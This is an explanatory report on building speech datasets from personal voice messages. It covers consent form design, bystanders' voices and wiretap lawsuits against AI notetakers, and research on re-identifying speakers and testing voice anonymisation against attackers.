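| Recipients | Anyone on the internet | Registered users who accept the access terms | Students on the course and its teaching staff | Organisations that sign an agreement and submit a proposal |
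| Licence | An open licence such as CC0, plus an acceptable use policy | Access terms, then CC BY-NC 4.0 | None; students may make no further copies | Data use agreement |
| Commercial use | Yes | No | Outside the stated purpose | Yes, but only signatories may have the data |
| Risks named | Others may copy the voice and make it say things the speaker never said | None in the handbook's outline of the form | "No significant risks" | Identification and theft, which recipients promise to prevent |
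| Withdrawal | At any time; no guarantee that downloaders will comply | At any time; CLEAR Global informs known downloaders | At any time; students must stop using the recordings | At any time; recipients remove the data from future experiments |
| Effect on trained models | No mention | No mention | No mention | No mention of models already trained |

Kyutai gives the clearest warning. It tells people not to contribute if they don't want others to reproduce their voice for purposes they might find harmful, and admits that it can do little to enforce its own rules. It also lets contributors consent separately to model training and public release, but under its terms, anyone who submits a recording grants a perpetual licence for both. A contributor who ticked only one box would have a strong argument that their choice overrides the terms, but they shouldn't have to make it. Kyutai also plans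 to publish an embedding of each voice, so people who download the dataset won't have to compute one. Kyutai says in its policy that these embeddings can help to identify or mimic the speaker.

CLEAR Global comes closest to a real "ASR only" rule, since downloaders agree to process the data only to train ASR models. The literal wording excludes testing models on the data, although CLEAR Global tests its own models on part of it. The rule also doesn't suit everything on the platform. In its first pilot, CLEAR Global collected about 68 hours of Hausa, including 10 hours for speech synthesis, which need a different rule and a different explanation to the speakers.

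The Speech Accessibility Project's *Frequently asked questions* describe another way to set limits. Companies may build products with the recordings but may not share the recordings with anyone who hasn't signed. The project can therefore give participants a fairly concrete idea of who will have their recordings, which is about 65 organisations according to its *Conduct research through the project*. The project, which the University of Illinois runs, also turns away residents of Illinois, Texas and Washington because of their states' privacy laws.

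Edinburgh can make the most reliable promises because it asks for little. Students record about five utterances from a short text, share them only with the class, and know that the university will delete the recordings at the end of the academic year. "No significant risks" is a defensible description of that arrangement but would be misleading in a form for Ana's voice messages.

The University of Edinburgh's *Participant Consent Form* from the previous year has six statements, each with a yes and a no box. A student can tick "no" to sharing recordings with the class, but then can't really take part, since sharing them is the point of the exercise. Such boxes have some value because they make people confirm each part of the arrangement, but they don't let anyone choose a different one.

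### What speakers understand and accept

Many people seem willing to help improve speech recognition. In *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), a survey at four sites in the United States, 160 of 212 people (75.5%) said they would give voice samples to improve recognition of diverse dialects. Another 17.9% said they might and 6.6% refused. The share who agreed ranged from 61.9% in Atlanta to 88.1% in Miami Beach. The question was about improving recognition, so their answers don't show that they would agree to have their voices published or cloned.

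Recruiting people is harder than asking whether they would help. The Speech Accessibility Project (2025) reports that its partner organisations put it in touch with 4,500 potential participants, of whom nearly 2,000 enrolled. Some didn't know or trust the project, or associated research with bad experiences. The other 2,500 didn't necessarily refuse, since the project also turned people down. In the first phase, its speech specialists rejected 463 of 746 people with Parkinson's disease because their speech was within normal limits.

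There is little direct evidence on how well people understand these forms, but medical consent offers a rough comparison. *Privacy in Sensor-Driven Human Data Collection* (2014) cites a 1980 study in which only 60% of patients understood the purpose and nature of the procedure they had agreed to. The patients thought consent forms were meant to protect the doctor. Reading a voice corpus form may be easier than facing a medical procedure, but the consequences of signing it are more remote and depend on technology that may not exist yet.

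For voice itself there are mostly arguments and good practices, not measurements. *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?* (2022) argues that Amazon's spoken consent for Alexa is much more convenient but may undermine informed consent. It is a position paper that proposes research, so it doesn't estimate how many users misunderstood. Two speech projects have taken sensible precautions. The organisers of *IndicVoices* (2024), a corpus of Indian languages, gave all instructions in participants' native languages. In the Speech Accessibility Project, a mentor makes sure that each participant understands the form before recording begins.

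Maintainers could test the form by asking twenty volunteers to read it and then say whether a stranger might download their clips, whether software could copy their voice, and whether deleting their clips would change a model already trained on them. If half of them got the last question wrong, the maintainers would know to rewrite the form's explanation of deletion.

### A possible form for Ana's corpus

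The following sample wording is for a version of Ana's corpus that people must register to download. A complete legal form would also have to identify the maintainers and ask expressly about sensitive data, such as remarks about health.

> We collect voice messages to train and test software that turns speech into text, including versions for particular accents. Developers may also use your recordings to build general speech models.
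>
> ☐ Companies may use my recordings to develop products.
>
> Nobody may use your recordings to make speech that sounds like you, to recognise you, or to guess your health, feelings or origin. We can't control what people later do with a model trained on your recordings. They might use it to monitor calls or adapt it to detect illnesses.
>
> Anyone who registers and accepts these rules can download the recordings. We remove your name, but people who know you, or software that compares voices, could still recognise you. Someone could break the rules and copy your voice.
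>
> You can ask us to delete your recordings at any time. We will delete our copies and ask registered users to delete theirs, but we can't make sure they do. Models already trained on your recordings may stay in use.

The opening paragraph covers training, testing, fine-tuning and pre-training but uses only the first two terms, which people know from ordinary life. "General speech models" is the weakest phrase in the form, because few readers will know what it means. The third paragraph helps by giving examples of what such a model could end up doing.

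The form has a checkbox for commercial use because speakers are likely to disagree about it and the maintainers can act on the answer. If Ana refuses, they can leave her clips out of the version that companies may use. The maintainers could also offer a choice about pre-training, but the form leaves it out because someone who refused might wrongly believe that her clips could never benefit another task. Ordinary speech recognisers can also be reused for other tasks.

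The exclusions apply to the recordings, over which the maintainers have at least some control. The form states that they do not cover later uses of a model trained on those recordings. It mentions monitoring because developers build recognisers to transcribe speech, including phone calls. Ana can decide not to contribute if that possible use troubles her.

The wording "anyone who registers" is deliberately blunt. CLEAR Global's *8.1 Sharing data on Hugging Face and platform access* explains that users of its gated datasets usually get access automatically after giving some basic information about their plans. A phrase such as "approved researchers" would suggest a stricter check.

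The sentence on recognition replaces the usual claim that the recordings are anonymous. Ana can't use the form to consent on behalf of her brother or the other people audible in her messages.

The last paragraph distinguishes the maintainers' copies from other users' copies and from trained models. None of the four projects does this completely. The wording is "may stay in use" because some developers might agree to retrain or withdraw a model, but Ana shouldn't contribute assuming they will.

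### The price of more choices

Each additional checkbox makes the form longer and the corpus harder to manage. Five independent yes-or-no choices give 32 possible combinations. The maintainers could record the answers next to each clip and let downloaders filter the clips themselves, but then everyone receives all the clips, including those they have no permission to use. Separate downloads are safer but take more work to keep up to date when a speaker changes their mind.

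The corpus also shrinks for some users. If three quarters of Ana's 1,000 fellow contributors ticked the company box, companies would get about 500 of the 670 hours. If the form also had a box for general speech models, and three quarters ticked it independently of their choice on the company box, a company building such a model would get about 375 hours.

The effect of refusals depends on who refuses. In the Parkinson's experiment, increasing the audiobook training data from 100 to 960 hours lowered the WER on new sentences by only about six percentage points. The 151 hours from people with the disease helped far more. Losing a few speakers from a small group may therefore do more damage than losing many hours of speech that resembles the rest of the corpus. The gap between Atlanta and Miami Beach in the dialect survey suggests that refusals may not be spread evenly.

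A consent form that asks for too little can prevent researchers from sharing the recordings later. Project Euphonia, an earlier effort to collect disordered speech, greatly improved recognition, but Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues explain that its data can't go to other researchers because the original consent didn't cover that. The Speech Accessibility Project had to collect new recordings from people who can find recording tiring. A separate question about sharing, asked at the start, might have saved some of them the effort.

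Public release is the choice most worth offering separately, and recent projects have done so. *RedVox* (2026), a multilingual test of speech models' safety, let volunteers contribute recordings without agreeing to their release. *SteerDuplex* (2026), a dataset for spoken dialogue, paid contributors $25 to $40 an hour and told them that their raw audio would be released only with their consent. To offer this choice, Ana's maintainers would have to keep some clips on their own servers for training and testing, and publish the rest. They would also have to pay for the computing and do the work for outside developers, but speakers could help without giving strangers recordings of their voices.

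## Other people's voices in personal recordings

Ana's voice messages involve other people, unlike prompts read aloud on a recording website. In some of them, her brother talks to her from the next room, and in another she tells a friend about a colleague's divorce. Her brother is a bystander, meaning someone audible in a recording who hasn't joined the dataset. The colleague can't be heard, but Ana's account of the divorce is also the colleague's personal data.

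A clip in which Ana and her brother both speak is data about both of them, and her permission covers only the maintainers' use of data about her. If he later asks them to delete the clip, her wish to keep it public doesn't cancel his request.

Different rules govern making a recording, donating it and training on it. Someone who is allowed to make a recording isn't necessarily allowed to donate it, and developers aren't necessarily allowed to train on it once it has been donated.

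### Making the recording

The US federal Wiretap Act generally allows someone to record a conversation if one party to it consents, as Bleicher and Landis (2026) explain in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*. An American in Ana's position could therefore record her own phone calls without telling the other person, unless she recorded them to commit a separate crime or civil wrong.

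Some states require more than one party's consent. Section 632 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) forbids recording a confidential conversation without the consent of all parties, and Section 632.7 applies a similar rule to certain mobile and cordless calls. California's rule can also cover recordings made in other states. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied it to calls with Californian clients that a brokerage had recorded in Georgia, where one party's consent was enough.

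One-party consent has to come from a party to the conversation. Ana's consent therefore covers her brother's answer to a question she shouts to him, but not his call to his doctor that her phone picks up from across the room, because she isn't a party to that call. Legal protection for what he says on the call then depends partly on whether he could reasonably expect privacy.

In the EU, rules on secret recording come from national law. Germany's criminal code, for example, makes it a crime to record someone's private speech without authorisation or to pass on such a recording.

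### Giving it to a dataset

Under Article 2(2)(c), the GDPR doesn't apply to what an individual does in the course of a "purely personal or household activity". Because of this household exemption, Ana needs no legal basis to keep a recording of her brother's voice on her phone or send it to a friend.

In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that the household exemption, which was already in the older data protection directive, doesn't cover putting personal data on the internet where an indefinite number of people can see it. The case concerned a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a web page and mentioned that one of them had injured her foot and was working half-time. The court treated the injury as health data. Ana would be doing much the same if she uploaded her messages to an open corpus, and a remark about her colleague's illness could be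 just as sensitive. Giving the recordings to a gated corpus reaches fewer people, but it is still hard to describe as a household activity.

The corpus's maintainers can't use the household exemption, because their work on the corpus isn't a household activity. They need a legal basis for the brother's data, and Article 14 normally requires them to inform people whose data they received from someone else. They don't have to do so if it would take disproportionate effort, particularly in research, but they must then protect people in other ways, such as by publishing the information.

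If the brother mentions his own illness in a clip, the maintainers also need an exception to the ban on using health data. They can't easily argue that he "manifestly made public" the remark, because Ana uploaded it.

### The Spoken British National Corpus 2014

A project can collect household conversations with everyone's consent. *The Spoken BNC2014* (Love, Dembry and colleagues, 2017) describes how Lancaster University and Cambridge University Press gathered 1,251 recordings of informal British English, containing 11.5 million words from 668 speakers. Members of the public recorded conversations with friends and family on their own smartphones between 2012 and 2016.

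All speakers had to give informed consent before the recording began. The research team had no contact with the people contributors chose to record, so the contributors collected the consent forms, along with details such as each speaker's age, birthplace and occupation. The project paid contributors £18 for each hour of usable recording, but only after they had completed the paperwork for everyone in it.

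That rule gave contributors a good reason not to skip anyone. It also meant that the person explaining the form would lose money if a friend refused to sign. Refusing may be awkward at a family dinner, and the researchers couldn't hear how the contributor had asked. Even so, unlike Ana's brother, each speaker had a chance to say no before anyone pressed record.

The project released the conversations as text. The team replaced speakers' names with codes, and transcribers did the same for names of people and places and other potentially identifying details in the conversations. Researchers have been able to search the transcripts online since September 2017 and download them since late 2018. Lancaster University restricts them to non-commercial research and teaching, and its licence forbids users from trying to undo the anonymisation.

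Love and colleagues withheld the audio because they couldn't de-identify it within the project, though they hoped to find funding to do so later. The transcripts are enough for a linguist studying grammar, but they are nearly useless for training a speech recogniser without the audio, so a speech corpus can't simply copy this solution. No one asked the people whom the speakers talked about for consent, and their privacy depends entirely on how well the transcribers removed identifying details.

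### Neon

Neon, an app launched in September 2025, also paid people to record their phone calls. Malwarebytes' *Neon App pays users to record their phone calls* (2025) quotes Neon's plan to sell the data to AI companies for "developing, training, testing, and improving machine learning models". The app reached second place among free iPhone apps, according to Gizmodo, and Techlomedia's *Viral call recording app Neon pulled offline after major security flaw* (2025) reports more than 75,000 downloads in one day.

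Within about a week, reporters from the news site TechCrunch found that any logged-in Neon user could access other users' calls. CyberInsider's *Call recording app Neon exposed all user communications in major leak* explains that they watched the app's network traffic and found that its servers didn't check who was entitled to which file. The exposed data included recordings, transcripts, the time and length of calls, and the phone numbers of the people at the other end. The reporters did not show that anyone else had exploited the flaw.

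The call-recording app Neon partly avoided collecting other people's voices. According to iDrop News' *This Popular Call Recording App Wasn’t Just Selling Your Data*, most files contained only the Neon user's side of the call, except when both callers used the app. But half a conversation can still reveal a lot about the person who isn't heard. For example, anyone who found "I'm so sorry about your diagnosis" next to the other caller's phone number would know who had been diagnosed.

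Neon's founder, Alex Kiam, took the servers down after TechCrunch alerted him to a security flaw. He told Gizmodo that the team was fixing it and conducting a security audit, but his email to users presented the pause as a privacy measure and didn't mention the flaw. Many of the people those users had called probably didn't get the email, since they weren't necessarily users themselves.

Better security would have prevented the exposure, but it wouldn't have given the people on the other end a say in whether the recordings were sold. The British corpus required a form from each speaker before it paid anyone, while Neon relied mainly on leaving out the other person's voice.

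### Training on other people's meetings

An EU developer who trains on Ana's clips needs a legal basis for using her brother's voice as well as hers. The developer would find it harder to justify relying on legitimate interests for him, because Ana at least expected somebody to build software with her recordings.

In the United States, the clearest disputes about training on bystanders' speech concern AI notetakers, which transcribe video meetings. When one participant switches the software on, everyone else is in much the same position as Ana's brother.

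Justin Brewer had no account with the notetaking company Otter.ai when another participant used its software in a Zoom meeting in February 2025. His complaint that August, *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), alleges that Otter used meetings like his to train its speech recognition without participants' consent. According to the privacy policy quoted in the complaint, Otter trains on "de-identified audio recordings" and on transcripts that may contain personal information. Otter also asks customers in the policy to make sure they have permission from co-workers, friends and other third parties. Brewer's lawyers point out that a rival, Read.ai, lets any participant stop the recording.

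A court combined four lawsuits against Otter, the AI meeting assistant company. According to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026), the combined complaint alleges, among other things, that Otter creates voiceprints to recognise speakers across meetings. Otter answered that it merely provides a service for the account holder or meeting host.

In August 2026, Judge Eumi K. Lee let the main claims against Otter.ai proceed under the federal Wiretap Act, CIPA and the Illinois biometric privacy law (MLex, *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed*, 2026). She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that Otter's defence didn't end the case because the plaintiffs had plausibly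 alleged that Otter kept conversations for its own commercial purposes, including developing models. They could therefore argue that it was a third-party eavesdropper under California law and not just the host's tool. The judge hasn't decided whether the allegations are true.

The federal claim is more difficult, because the account holder's consent would normally defeat it. The plaintiffs rely on the exception for recordings made for a criminal or wrongful purpose. According to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A*, they argue that training on people's conversations for profit is such a purpose. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026), written before the ruling, doubts that this argument works in similar cases. The Ninth Circuit requires a wrongful purpose beyond the recording itself. Training at least seems to be a separate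 act, since a company can transcribe a meeting without training on it.

Other suits test different facts:

- **Fireflies.ai.** In her *Fireflies.ai Complaint* (2025), Katelin Cruz of Illinois alleges that the notetaker captured her voiceprint when it analysed her voice to work out which statements were hers. Another participant had switched it on. Barnes & Thornburg listed the case as pending in August 2026, with no ruling on the merits.
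- **Granola.** This notetaker takes audio from the customer's own computer, so no visible bot joins the meeting. A suit from July 2026 alleges that it trains on anonymised meeting data by default on some plans. Customers can opt out, but participants without accounts can't.
- **SoundHound.** A woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant heard that the call "will be recorded". She alleges that this didn't tell her that an AI company was receiving the call and keeping the information to improve its models.

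Companies have also won some lawsuits. According to the lawyer Vivian Wen, a federal judge dismissed a suit over Google's Gemini assistant in July 2026 because the plaintiffs alleged only that it could have used their private communications, not that it had. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint. Another court found that RingCentral's AI analysis of patients' calls fell within the Wiretap Act's exception for communication providers acting in the ordinary course of business, according to JD Supra's *Key ECPA decision outlines important exceptions to the Wiretap Act*.

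These cases only partly apply to speech corpora. Wiretap claims concern companies that capture a conversation as it happens, whereas Ana's maintainers would receive an old file. An app like Neon, which recorded calls in progress, is much closer to the notetakers.

### What to do about Ana's brother

Suppose the brother is audible in 24 of Ana's 240 clips, or four minutes out of 40. In eight of those clips, he speaks only when she is silent. In the other 16, they talk over each other or he is in the background.

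**Asking him** lets the maintainers keep all the audio if he agrees. They should ask him themselves, because consent must be his own and informed, and Ana may not explain that strangers can download the clips. They would also have to add him to the linking file in case he later changed his mind. If each of the corpus's 1,000 contributors had recorded three bystanders, the maintainers would have to reach 3,000 people, many of whom wouldn't remember the conversation. Asking before recording, as the British project did, is far easier.

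**Cutting his turns** saves little audio. If an editor removes three seconds of his speech from each of the eight easy clips, 56 seconds of them remain. In the other 16, cutting him out would remove Ana's words too or leave gaps in her sentences, so the editor would probably discard those clips. The dataset loses about three minutes instead of four, and somebody has to do the editing.

Finding the right turns can also be difficult. Love and colleagues warn that transcribers' speaker labels are wrong about 40% of the time on average in recordings with four or more speakers, which make up almost a quarter of their corpus. Ana would recognise her brother more reliably, but she would have to listen to everything. Software can separate the voices by computing an embedding for each stretch of speech, but then the maintainers would be measuring the voice of someone who never joined. Cruz is suing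 Fireflies over much the same processing.

**Masking names** means silencing them in the audio and replacing them in the transcript. Speakers recorded for the first British National Corpus in the early 1990s were promised that the tapes would be "completely anonymous". Before releasing the audio, the Oxford University Phonetics Laboratory muted the passages that the transcripts marked as anonymised, and individually checked more than 18,710 of these marks. At one minute each, the checks would take over 310 hours.

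Masking protects the divorced colleague more than the brother, whose voice stays in the clip. People can still sometimes identify the colleague from the rest of what Ana says. Masking also removes examples of names, which speech recognisers need for training.

**Dropping the clips** removes his voice completely if someone has found all 24. It also removes a tenth of Ana's contribution and, if other contributors' messages were similar, would remove 67 of the corpus's 670 hours. The corpus would mostly lose examples of interruptions and background talk, which a recogniser for everyday speech must handle. It would also lose more speech from people who share crowded homes or look after children, and so represent them less well. Ana's remarks about her brother would remain in her other clips.

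A sensible rule would be for the maintainers to drop any clip in which another person is audible unless that person has agreed, and to accept only messages that the contributor sent. They should also leave out the clip involving the colleague, because asking the colleague for consent would reveal that Ana had been discussing the divorce.

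## How a speaker is re-identified, and how far altering the voice prevents it

After the maintainers remove the 24 clips that include Ana's brother, 36 minutes of her own voice remain in the corpus under the label "speaker 417". Someone who downloads these recordings could learn about her in four ways, and a measure that prevents one may not prevent the others.

| What someone learns | Example | What they need |
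|---|---|---|
| Her name, from her voice | Software matches speaker 417 to a video Ana posted under her own name | A named recording of her |
| That two unnamed recordings share a speaker | Speaker 417 turns out to be speaker 88 in a corpus of calls to a health line | Another recording of her, named or not |
| Facts about her | Software guesses her age, gender and accent | Labelled recordings of other people |
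| Her name, from her words | She mentions her street and her employer | A transcript |

Linking two unnamed recordings can harm Ana because it combines what she revealed in both. If anyone later identifies speaker 88, they also identify speaker 417.

### From a similarity score to a match

A matching program computes one embedding from Ana's clip and another from a recording of a known speaker. It uses the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings as a similarity score, and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold its user chose.

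No threshold perfectly separates same-person pairs from different-person pairs, because two clips of Ana, one recorded when she had a cold, can score lower than a clip of Ana paired with a clip of her cousin. The false-match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the program wrongly reports as matches. The hit rate is the share of comparisons between two recordings of the same person that it correctly reports as matches, and the miss rate is the share that it doesn't. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but more misses.

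Researchers usually summarise a matcher's performance by its equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the false-match rate and the miss rate are equal. An EER of 0% means perfect matching and 50% means guessing. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports an EER of 4.6% for a matcher on ordinary audiobook recordings, the average of 8.8% for women and 0.4% for men.

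A search can fail even when the EER is low, because it compares one voice with thousands of others. At a false-match rate of 4.6%, a search through 100,000 voices would return about 4,600 wrong people. Anyone trying to find Ana would therefore choose a stricter threshold.

### How many matches are right

Suppose someone has collected 100,000 named voices from public videos, including Ana's, and compares an unnamed recording of her with all of them. Their matcher has a false-match rate of 0.1%, so it wrongly matches about 100 of the other 99,999 people. It has a 95% chance of also matching Ana. If it does, she is one of about 101 matches, so fewer than 1% of the matches are correct.

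With *h* for the hit rate, *f* for the false-match rate and *N* for the number of voices in the pool, the share of matches that are right is:

*h* / (*h* + *f* × (*N* − 1))

If Ana's age band, gender and accent cut the pool to 500 people, the search produces an average of 0.5 false matches. The share of matches that are correct is then 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.5), or about two in three. The share rises because the metadata has removed most of the people the matcher could confuse with her, not because the matcher has improved.

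This calculation assumes that Ana is in the pool. If there is only a one in ten chance that the collection includes her, the share of correct matches in the pool of 500 falls to about one in six. The calculation also keeps the false-match rate at 0.1%, which is probably too low for the smaller pool, since people of the same age, gender and accent tend to sound more alike.

### The Mayo Clinic experiments

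Wiepert, Malin and colleagues (2024), in *Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets*, tested how an attacker might identify patients from recordings of their voices. Their hypothetical attacker collects recordings of named speakers from the web and tries to name as many people as possible in a released dataset from the sound alone.

The researchers began with VoxCeleb because they needed thousands of speakers. The attacker had between 1,000 and 7,205 named speakers, and the released set contained one recording each of between 150 and 1,000 unnamed speakers. Only five people were in both sets. The researchers set a strict threshold, treating a false match as far worse than a missed one, and repeated each test with 50 random selections of speakers.

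The attacker has to compare every named speaker with every unnamed one. With roughly 100,000 comparisons, the software found two of the five people on average and made 0.02 false matches for each correct one. With six million, it still found about two, but made 1.41 false matches for each correct one, so about 41% of its matches were right. The rate of false matches per comparison stayed fairly stable, at around one in 2.4 million.

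That is about 2,400 times stricter than the 0.1% in Ana's example. At this rate, searching 100,000 voices for her would produce a false match about once in every 24 searches. But the search would probably miss her, as the software missed three of the five people in the experiment.

In another test, everyone in the released set was also in the attacker's collection. Even with six million comparisons, there was less than one false match for every hundred correct ones. In the realistic tests, most of the attacker's errors came from people who had no true match.

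The second experiment used 19,195 recordings of 941 Mayo Clinic patients doing exercises from speech examinations. The attacker had named recordings of 500 patients repeating sentences and tried to identify 55 unnamed patients, five of whom were among the 500. When the unnamed patients also repeated sentences, there were 0.54 false matches for each correct one. When they read a passage aloud, there were 1.09. The other exercises gave very different results depending on what the attacker had to compare them with:

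| Exercise by the unnamed patients | False matches per correct match, if the attacker has sentences | If the attacker has the same exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating words | 0.72 | 2.02 |
| Repeating "puh-tuh-kuh" | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Repeating one syllable quickly | 8 | 1.17 |
| Holding a vowel ("aaah") | 98.5 | 0.39 |

A recording of a held vowel is hard to match to the same person speaking in sentences, but easy to compare with another held vowel. A hospital could therefore release recordings of held vowels at low risk, as long as nobody has other recordings of the same patients holding vowels, labelled with their names.

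Wiepert and colleagues conclude that "in practice, the reidentification risk appears small". This is reasonable for an attacker with no particular target. Their software had been trained on most of the VoxCeleb speakers, which probably made the attack look stronger than it would be in reality. But the attacker had no metadata and only one clip from each unnamed speaker, so the attack was weaker than one on Ana's corpus would be.

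### Searching for one person with many clips

An acquaintance who suspects that Ana contributed has a much easier task, because he only has to compare a voice message she once sent him with the corpus's 1,000 speakers, instead of making millions of comparisons. At the strict false-match rate from the VoxCeleb experiment, he would almost never get a false match. Wiepert and colleagues warn that participants who tell people they took part in a study effectively reduce the attacker's collection to one person.

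The acquaintance can also use all of Ana's clips, because the corpus groups them under one speaker number. Averaging the embeddings of many clips reduces the effect of a cold or street noise in any one clip.

More recent research shows how much this helps. In *VoxTubeS*, Zhang, Lu and Yamagishi (2026) used speech from openly licensed YouTube videos and averaged the embeddings of 30 clips per speaker. Among 1,000 speakers, the software picked the right person essentially every time. Everyone it searched for was in the pool, which made the task easier. Clips from the same person's videos also probably often share a microphone and a room, so a search across different sources would be harder. Still, the result is much stronger than two out of five, and corpora like Ana's contain far more than 30 clips of each speaker.

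Linkability is the probability that the closest voice in a pool belongs to the right person. *Legally validated evaluation framework for voice anonymization* (Vauquier, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) derives this measure from EU guidance on anonymisation and pairs it with a measure of singling out, which means isolating one person's data without necessarily learning their name.

### How software disguises a voice

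Voice anonymisation changes a recording so that the speaker sounds like someone else but says the same words. Despite its name, it doesn't necessarily make the recording anonymous under the GDPR.

Most voice anonymisation systems extract the speech sounds, the pitch and an embedding of the speaker from the recording. They replace the embedding with that of another person or an invented voice, then synthesise new speech from the replacement and the original sounds and pitch. A simpler method transcribes the recording and has a synthetic voice read out the text, which removes the original voice completely but also loses the speaker's intonation and rhythm.

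The three-step method fails because the representation of speech sounds and the pitch also carry the speaker's identity, not just the embedding. In *Differentially Private Speaker Anonymization* (2022), Shamsabadi, Vauquier and colleagues trained software to recognise 921 audiobook readers from these two components. It identified the reader correctly 97% of the time from the representation of speech sounds and 37% of the time from pitch.

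They then added random noise to both, using differential privacy, which guarantees that no output is more than e^ε times as likely to come from one clip as from any other. A smaller ε means more noise and stronger protection. At ε = 1, where the factor is about 2.7, the software's accuracy fell to 14% when it used speech sounds and 5% when it used pitch. A matcher's EER was 30% on speech that the team synthesised from the noisy features, compared with 15% with the standard method. But the WER of a recogniser trained and tested on the disguised speech rose from 5% to 7%.

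### Testing a disguise against someone who knows it

The VoicePrivacy Challenge, a series of public evaluations that began in 2020, has become the usual test of systems that disguise voices. One group of researchers builds the systems, and matching software is run on the disguised speech to see whether it can still identify the speakers.

A naive attacker would compare a disguised clip with ordinary recordings of Ana and probably fail, because the disguise has changed how she sounds. The challenge assumes an attacker who has the same anonymisation software. This attacker disguises their own recordings of Ana too, and trains a matcher on large amounts of disguised speech to learn which traces of a speaker remain. The assumption is sensible for a public corpus, because its maintainers would normally describe how they altered the recordings.

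Thirteen teams submitted 36 systems to the 2024 challenge. Six systems raised the equal error rate (EER) from 4.6% to at least 40%, although two of them broke the challenge's rules. The highest EER, 49.5%, came from a system that transcribed the speech and had a synthetic voice read it out. The speech recogniser used for testing made errors on 3.75% of words in that system's output, compared with 1.85% in the original recordings.

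Those results proved too optimistic. In a follow-up competition, other teams tried to break seven of the disguises, including four of those that had reached 40%. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025) report that the best attackers reduced the EER by 25% to 44% relative to the standard attacker, but still describe the best disguises as moderate protection, with EERs above 25%. The organisers' 2026 account gives the EERs after the stronger attacks as at least 20% in one passage and below 20% in another.

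Testing against a weak attacker can make poor voice anonymisation look effective. *The Risks and Detection of Overestimated Privacy Protection in Voice Anonymisation* (2025) reports a worst case in which performance was overstated by 74% in relative terms.

The EER can also miss leaks that another measure detects. Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure*, compared each disguised voice with 40 reference speakers and recorded where the true speaker ranked. With a perfect disguise, the true speaker would be equally likely to take any of the 40 positions. The researchers express a departure from this in bits, as log₂(*N* × *p*), where *N* is the number of speakers and *p* is the probability of the rank observed. If the true speaker ranked first in half of the comparisons, that rank would reveal log₂(40 × 0.5), or about 4.3 of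 the 5.3 bits needed to identify one person among 40. One system in the 2024 challenge had an EER just above 40%, but the true speaker still ranked near the top in many cases.

In a related criticism, Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) argue in *VoxGuard* that researchers should judge a disguise at very low false-match rates, where an attacker can trust the few matches that come up. In their tests, informed attackers with similar equal error rates (EERs) differed by orders of magnitude at those low false-match rates. Low false-match rates matter in a search because a confident identification exposes that person even if the matcher fails on everyone else.

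### Who remains recognisable

If some people's voices were always easy to recognise even after being altered, maintainers could warn those people or leave out their recordings. Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, looked for such people among 4,949 contributors to Common Voice.

The researchers disguised the clips with two systems, then tried to identify the speakers with three matchers, each trained on speech disguised by the same system. The matchers used one, three or five clips per person, which gave 18 combinations of system, matcher and clip count. For each contributor, the researchers ran 55 searches through pools of 21 to 22,024 speakers and counted how often the closest voice was the contributor's.

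With one clip, most contributors were almost never linked to their other recordings, but with five, most were linked correctly in all 55 searches, including those in the largest pool. One contributor may be safe while another is found every time, and few people scored in between, so an average would describe the risk to hardly anyone.

However, the people who were easiest and hardest to link changed from one combination to the next. Contributors counted as easy to link if they scored in the top quarter for a given combination, and hard to link if they scored in the bottom quarter. Only five people were easy to link in all 18 combinations, and 166 were hard to link in all of them. About 87% were easy to link at least once, and 92% were hard to link at least once. Changing the disguise or the number of clips altered the lists more than changing the matcher did, but even when only the matcher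 changed, the two lists of easy targets shared on average only about 39% of their combined names.

These labels are relative to other contributors, so they don't mean the same thing in every test. Someone in the bottom quarter when the attacker has five clips may still be easier to find than someone in the top quarter when the attacker has one. Ana's maintainers therefore can't test one matcher, remove the speakers it recognises and promise the others that they are safe. Publishing fewer clips per speaker, or giving each clip a separate speaker number, would do more to protect everyone, although software could partly undo the second measure by grouping similar voices.

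### What a new voice leaves unchanged

People differ in how they speak as well as in how their voices sound. Many disguises preserve rhythm and speaking rate, and Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi (2025) built attacks from these features in *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems*. Chandra and colleagues also used a matcher trained to use rhythm, accent and speaking style. It did slightly worse than an ordinary matcher on undisguised speech but better on six of the seven disguises.

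The words can identify someone too. *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (2026) examined a disguise that transcribes audiobooks and reads them out in a new voice. With all timing information removed, the sequence of speech sounds alone still gave an EER of 32.3%. The readers were partly recognisable by their books, because two passages from the same novel share names and vocabulary. The VoicePrivacy tests use the same audiobooks, so some of the leaks they measure come from the text and not from a poor disguise.

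Speakers can be identified by their words as well as their voices, because people have favourite expressions and often talk about the same people. According to *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio* (2025), researchers have identified speakers from vocabulary, sentence structure and the use of small words such as "of" and "but", even in automatic transcripts with errors. Silencing names doesn't remove these habits. The paper proposes using a language model to paraphrase the transcript. A synthetic voice would then say something the speaker never said, and a corpus of everyday speech would lose the spontaneous speech that makes it useful.

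An attacker can also build a profile of the speaker. Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026), in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, tried this with 72 celebrities. Software estimated each person's gender, age group, accent and profession from one clip, then searched named recordings for a celebrity with the same profile. If several matched, it picked one at random.

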